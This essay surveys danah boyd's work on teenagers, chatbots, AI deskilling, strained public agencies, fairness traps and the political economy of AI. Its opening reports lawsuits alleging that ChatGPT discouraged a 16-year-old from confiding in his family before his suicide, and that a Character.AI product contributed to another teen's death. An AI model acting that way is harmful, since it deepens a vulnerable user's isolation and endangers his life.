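That choice can go badly wrong. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia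 and several other families, so no court decided whether the product had caused her son's death.

The findings of trials and the claims in lawsuits can both be true, because a product may help most users and endanger a few. If 100 people try a chatbot and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100, which would be catastrophic among millions of users. OpenAI's defence also shows the limits of referrals, because when a chatbot tells a teenager to call a crisis line, someone has to be there to answer. In her 2022 post, boyd complained that big technology companies sent people in crisis to Crisis Text Line while contributing little or nothing to the cost.

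### Risk, harm and the price of waiting

boyd took up the question of blame in an essay of 9 October 2024, a month after the panel. Pixel Envy's *Risks and Harms, and Youth and Social Media* reads it as a response to people like Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* blames smartphones and social media for much of young people's distress.

boyd separates two questions. "Does social media harm teenagers?" asks about cause, and lawyers ask it in order to hold someone accountable. "Can social media be risky for teenagers?" asks about something people can manage. In the passages quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Moral Panic Is All About Confusing Risks & Harms*, she answers the second with "Of course", and adds that school, friendship and the kitchen are risky too. Children learn to cross a road through practice and instruction as well as through better street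 design. She doubts that anyone becomes able to navigate "digital streets" overnight on a 13th or 18th birthday, and she proposes outreach workers who would look for young people in trouble online.

The distinction is useful, but it does not settle who should reduce a risk. Towns, for example, teach children to cross roads and also set speed limits. boyd accepts that design can make some harms more likely, but she says that a product liability claim requires proof that the maker intended harm. Under American law, a maker can generally be liable for a defective design without having meant to hurt anyone. Her comparison with bullying also fits chatbots less well, because on social media another person writes the cruel message and the platform passes it on, while a chatbot's message comes from the product itself. A chatbot may therefore worsen a teenager's despair as well as make it visible.

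Some warnings about technology have been right. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and other public-health experts warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. The industry asked for proof, and American regulators began to phase lead out only in the 1970s, after two generations of children had breathed it. A history of panics that includes sewing machines and comic books but omits leaded petrol makes alarm about technology seem less reasonable than it is.

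As with the warnings of extinction, a precaution against an unlikely danger can be worth taking if its cost, *C*, is less than *pH*, the chance of serious damage times the damage the precaution would prevent. Much of boyd's argument is about *C*. A ban on social media can cut an isolated teenager off from friends, and a law that requires parental consent gives power to abusive parents as well as good ones. She has a strong case there. *C* is far smaller for a rule that makes a chatbot end a role-play and alert a trained person when a child talks of suicide, although such a rule also raises privacy questions. boyd's objections to age bans are no reason to wait for better evidence before adopting it.

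### What young people say about AI

In 2026 boyd was collecting new data on young people for the first time in years, in a project on technology and mental health sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health. In her February post, she reported an early finding from focus groups that some participants saw AI as "yet-another example of how adults are trying to destroy their future". She gave no numbers, and focus groups don't show how common a view is.

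boyd presented more data in her lecture at the Oxford Internet Institute on 15 June. The second half included findings on teenagers' attitudes to AI from Project Vibes, a research team led by Michele Ybarra. boyd called the findings "a doozy" on her blog afterwards but didn't say what they were.

The focus-group remark does not fit boyd's account of past moral panics, in which adults fear something young people enjoy. In this case, some young people are alarmed and adults are selling the technology. If boyd listens to these teenagers as she listened to teenagers on MySpace, she will have to treat their alarm as evidence about their lives, including the jobs they expect to lose or never get. She would then have to take worried parents just as seriously.

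## AI inside institutions: lost skills, strained organisations and the Edinburgh talk

boyd was already writing about the jobs that today's teenagers may never get in the spring of 2023. On 21 April she posted *Deskilling on the Job* (2023), which divides the debate about AI and work into two camps. "Camp Automation" expects machines to take most jobs, and its progressive wing wants a universal basic income for the people left without one. "Camp Augmentation" expects jobs to change. boyd leaned strongly towards Camp Augmentation, because past fantasies of automation had repeatedly ended with people working alongside machines. But she thought that such changes could do harm too. She considered rising inequality the most important danger. Another was deskilling, the loss of skill among workers, or across an occupation, when machines take over the tasks through which people learn.

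### Who trains the experts

Experts can lose skills they stop practising. boyd's example was airline pilots, which she returned to in her March 2025 speech. They train hard to fly a plane and then spend their careers monitoring the autopilot, so they become less able to take over when it fails. Beginners may never learn the skills at all. Young lawyers learn the profession by doing dull work that hardly requires a law degree, much of which a machine could do. boyd asked where future senior lawyers would come from if firms no longer needed juniors.

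She added that most employers had already stopped teaching people on the job, unlike the Royal Air Force, which taught her grandfather to fly. Belshaw, in *AI and work socialisation*, highlighted this as an important change that predated AI. The market may not correct it, because a law firm that pays to train a beginner can lose the trained lawyer to a rival. AI gives every firm a cheaper way to get the beginner's work done, so each firm can sensibly decide not to train beginners even if the profession then runs short of successors.

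Hilliger (2023), who was writing about AI and education at the time, replied within weeks in *"Deskilling" and AI as a Tool*. She could not follow the logic of "we will have no highly skilled people anymore", a sentence boyd had not written. boyd had asked how a society could make sure it had skilled people. Hilliger's broader objection is stronger. She argued that lamplighters disappeared because society stopped needing them, and that most people could still light a gas lamp. She also objected to arguing from the example of Captain Sully, because extreme cases are unrepresentative, and suggested that new tools might develop mental abilities nobody knew about.

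Research on pilots partly supports each of them. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced or switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was still mostly good, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or noticing a failed instrument.

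A study of doctors comes closer to what boyd feared. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so other changes, such as a busier schedule, could have contributed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have lost the habit of looking closely.

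The best evidence on beginners comes from American payroll records covering millions of workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to get help with them. Some of the fall may reflect companies that hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

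If the pattern is real, boyd's two camps can both be right about the same law firm, where AI helps the partners and replaces the trainees. Her question about successors also depends on how good AI becomes, because she assumed it would remain unable to do some legal work. A student who starts law school now will be a senior lawyer in the late 2030s, when AI may do most senior work as well. The profession would then need fewer successors, but it would still need people who could tell when the AI was wrong, and those people would have had less practice.

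### Strained organisations

boyd also asked what happens to the time a machine saves. If software fills in a doctor's paperwork, a hospital can give the doctor more rest or schedule more operations. She thought that employers usually choose the extra work, although dull tasks had served as a buffer against exhaustion.

By March 2024, boyd saw a decline that went far beyond online platforms. In her blog post about the Knight Foundation conversation, she borrowed "enshittification", Cory Doctorow's word for the way platforms get worse, and said that many workers' lives were getting worse too. She described AI as only part of "a story of greed and oppression" in which technology and law were tools. She had these concerns in mind when she spoke with Vertesi and the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom. By her account, the three somewhat evaded the organisers' instructions. They discussed failing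 systems, harmful technical fixes and why people should address social problems in a more "ecological" way.

boyd's account gives no example of a harmful fix, but she and Vertesi had just published two detailed cases of organisations under strain. Vertesi and boyd (2024), in *The Resource Bind*, argue that time and money have two meanings in a public agency. Engineers see spare weeks and spare funds as protection against things going wrong, while auditors and politicians see them as waste. An agency that keeps its reserves looks inefficient, and one that gives them up risks a breakdown. Whoever controls its budget or its deadline can therefore damage its reputation while its technology still works.

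At the Census Bureau, boyd observed more than a thousand hours of meetings and conducted 83 interviews. When the pandemic interrupted the 2020 count, the bureau planned to deliver its first figures in April 2021, four months late, after assurances that the White House supported an extension of the legal deadline. Congress never passed the extension, and in July the White House threatened a veto. Staff had planned 182 days for processing the data and ended up with 77. They called the new schedule "the happy path" because it would work only if nothing went wrong. Problems arose, and on 5 January 2021 the bureau's director, a political appointee, asked for incomplete data. Staff reported the request to the inspector general. The bureau delivered the figures in April, but by then lawsuits and political attacks had led many people to think the count was fatally flawed.

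Vertesi watched a similar struggle over money on Europa Clipper, NASA's mission to a moon of Jupiter. NASA measured the risk of an overrun as a percentage of each instrument's projected cost. An extra $2 million therefore set off a review of a $17 million magnetometer, while a $70 million instrument regularly had far larger increases without setting one off. NASA removed the scientist in charge and settled for a more basic magnetometer, which five years later had an estimated price of $80 million.

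Both cases show that a shortage of time or money can ruin reputations without a technical failure. They are weaker evidence that anyone intended that harm. Vertesi and boyd concede that their data could not reveal the political actors' true motives, and NASA's managers may only have wanted to control costs. The census also came under pressure from several sides, since lawsuits by civil-rights groups used up time.

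The argument applies to AI when an agency without reserves buys software to make up for missing staff. If the software fails, the agency takes the blame for a shortage that someone else created.

### The Edinburgh talk and the five traps

On 18 November 2024 boyd spoke in Edinburgh about responsible AI, the practices by which developers and regulators try to prevent harm. The abstract in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Here Be Dragons* (2024) gives the example of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it misbehaves. The talk was to explore the "traps" facing people who try to minimize harm, which the abstract doesn't name. They probably include those that she and her colleagues had identified in earlier research on fairness, which the talk drew on. The University of Vienna's *CS Talk mit danah boyd* (2025) has nearly the same abstract for a talk in January 2025.

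The earlier research is about programs that score people, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will turn up in court. Computer scientists often simplify a problem by describing a system only by its inputs and outputs. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness depends on much of what such descriptions leave out, and describe five abstraction traps. A county benefits office could fall into all five if it had a language model read applications and recommend decisions to its caseworkers.

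In the *framing trap*, designers examine the model and ignore the people who use it. Suppose the model wrongly recommends refusing 10 per cent of eligible applicants, whether they apply in English or Spanish. The model is fair by that measure. But if caseworkers catch half of the mistakes in English applications and only a fifth of those in Spanish, the office wrongly refuses 5 per cent of eligible English speakers and 8 per cent of eligible Spanish speakers, a difference that testing the model alone would not reveal.

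The *portability trap* is the mistake of moving a tool to a place where its assumptions fail. A model that works in a city where most applicants have payslips may misjudge farm workers who earn most of their income at harvest. Language models make this mistake more likely because their makers design them for almost every use. But an office can partly avoid it by giving a language model its local rules in plain English, which it could not do with the scoring programs of 2019.

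People fall into the *formalism trap* when they treat fairness as a number. The paper's example is COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups, and its maker replied that it was equally accurate for each. Nobody can calculate which test matters more. Refused applicants also need reasons and a chance to appeal, and neither test measures whether they get them.

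The *ripple effect trap* is forgetting that people change their behaviour in response to a new tool. The sociologist Steve Barley found that when two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over authority. At the benefits office, managers might double each caseworker's quota because the model had sped up reading applications. Caseworkers would then catch fewer mistakes, and new recruits might never learn to judge an application themselves.

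Finally, an office falls into the *solutionism trap* if it never asks whether it needs the technology. A shorter form or five more caseworkers might help more families.

Selbst and colleagues advise designers to include at least one social element, such as an organisation or a regulation, in their models. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the traps into questions for developers, including which values might "take a back seat" because nobody can quantify them. An office should also ask these questions about its existing practice. If it used to wrongly refuse 12 per cent of eligible English speakers and 15 per cent of eligible Spanish speakers, the system with the model would still be better for both groups, even though it is unequal.

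### Critics who accept the industry's story

In the interview with boyd and Doyuran, boyd also criticized her own side. Many of her peers, "dear friends even", had embraced the kind of inevitability talk she had heard from the technology industry for decades, and just as much of it. She compared good criticism to solving a Rubik's cube, which takes more than lining up a single face. A critic has to see how a technical system connects with the politics and money behind it. She then recommended the same trial and error as in her comparison with doctors.

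She named none of these critics, so it is hard to judge how common the fault is. Her essay on deskilling comes close to the same fault when she writes that pilots become less skilled over time, a claim the simulator study only partly supports. Anyone who follows her advice to try things also needs a way to find out whether they worked.

### What has been built to track AI's effects

In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, boyd complained in 2023 about "how little scaffolding there is" for evaluating AI's effects as they unfold. If pundits predict that AI will disrupt an industry, she asked, why not build a way to see whether it does?

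Governments and companies have since begun to track how AI is used and to test it for dangers. In September 2023 the Census Bureau began asking American businesses every two weeks whether they used AI. About 4 per cent said yes at first and about 9 per cent by mid-2025. In November 2023 Britain founded the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic has published figures since February 2025 on the tasks for which people use its chatbot, Claude. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used those figures to distinguish jobs that AI automates from jobs in which it helps workers.

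This evidence shows more about what AI can do and who uses it than about how that use affects people. Researchers can survey how many benefits offices use a language model without learning how many eligible families those offices refuse. The payroll records belong to a private company and the usage figures to an AI developer, so outsiders depend on what each chooses to share.

Budzyń and colleagues could detect a decline only because the clinics had records of how many adenomas doctors found before AI arrived. A benefits office would also have to measure its wrongful refusals before installing the model, and then keep handling some applications without it. An understaffed office is unlikely to do either.

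### From technical features to money and power

The five "decoys" in Vertesi and colleagues' 2026 paper, *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, are arguments over what AI is, whether it is inevitable, what it will disrupt, how to make it safe and how to regulate it. They argue that while critics are busy with these arguments, companies and investors gain control of chips, data centres, capital and labour. Even regulation can help them. Licensing AI developers, as Sam Altman asked Congress to do in May 2023, can protect established firms from newcomers.

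The paper criticizes the European Union's AI Act for often letting companies assess the risks of their own systems. It is more favorable to the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology firms deal with other businesses. It also suggests higher taxes on capital gains, stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to tax loopholes for investors.

Much of this extends boyd's earlier thinking. *The Structuring Work of Algorithms* (boyd, 2023) used the sociologist Manuel Castells's idea of "network-making power", the power to arrange connections among people, money and institutions to one's own advantage. boyd's example was shift-scheduling software, which could give workers the hours they want, but employers buy versions that often leave workers with too few hours to qualify for benefits. She blamed the financial and political setting for making such a design acceptable. The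 2026 paper adds detail on how AI companies and investors build these networks, and still argues that the future is not inevitable.

Her practical advice did change. In 2019 she and her colleagues wanted designers to build fairer systems by considering more of the social setting. In the 2026 paper, she and her co-authors warn that efforts to reduce bias, or to consult the people a system will affect, can help the industry expand. In 2023 boyd wanted more attention to skills at work. She and her co-authors now call research on how workplaces use AI important but incomplete, and compare a narrow focus on workers' use of a tool to cataloguing deck chairs on the *Titanic*. She once described AI developers as begging for regulation "from a seemingly sincere place", but in the paper she refuses to assume that Altman was sincere.

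The new approach offers another explanation for some job losses, since companies can blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. But ordinary cost-cutting would not by itself explain why young workers in occupations exposed to AI lost ground while older colleagues did not. The paper also gives little weight to what the technology can do, calling it "an effective chatbot or sloppy video generator", but an AI system that can do a trainee lawyer's work will change a law firm regardless of who owns the data centre.

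"Decoy" is also too convenient a label, because if studying the industry's products, making them safer or regulating them all count as helping it, it is hard to say what evidence could count against the theory. The label can also obscure practical problems like those in the benefits office. When the office wrongly refuses a family, somebody needs to find the mistake and reverse it. Higher taxes on capital gains might pay for more caseworkers, but those caseworkers would still have to check the model's recommendations.
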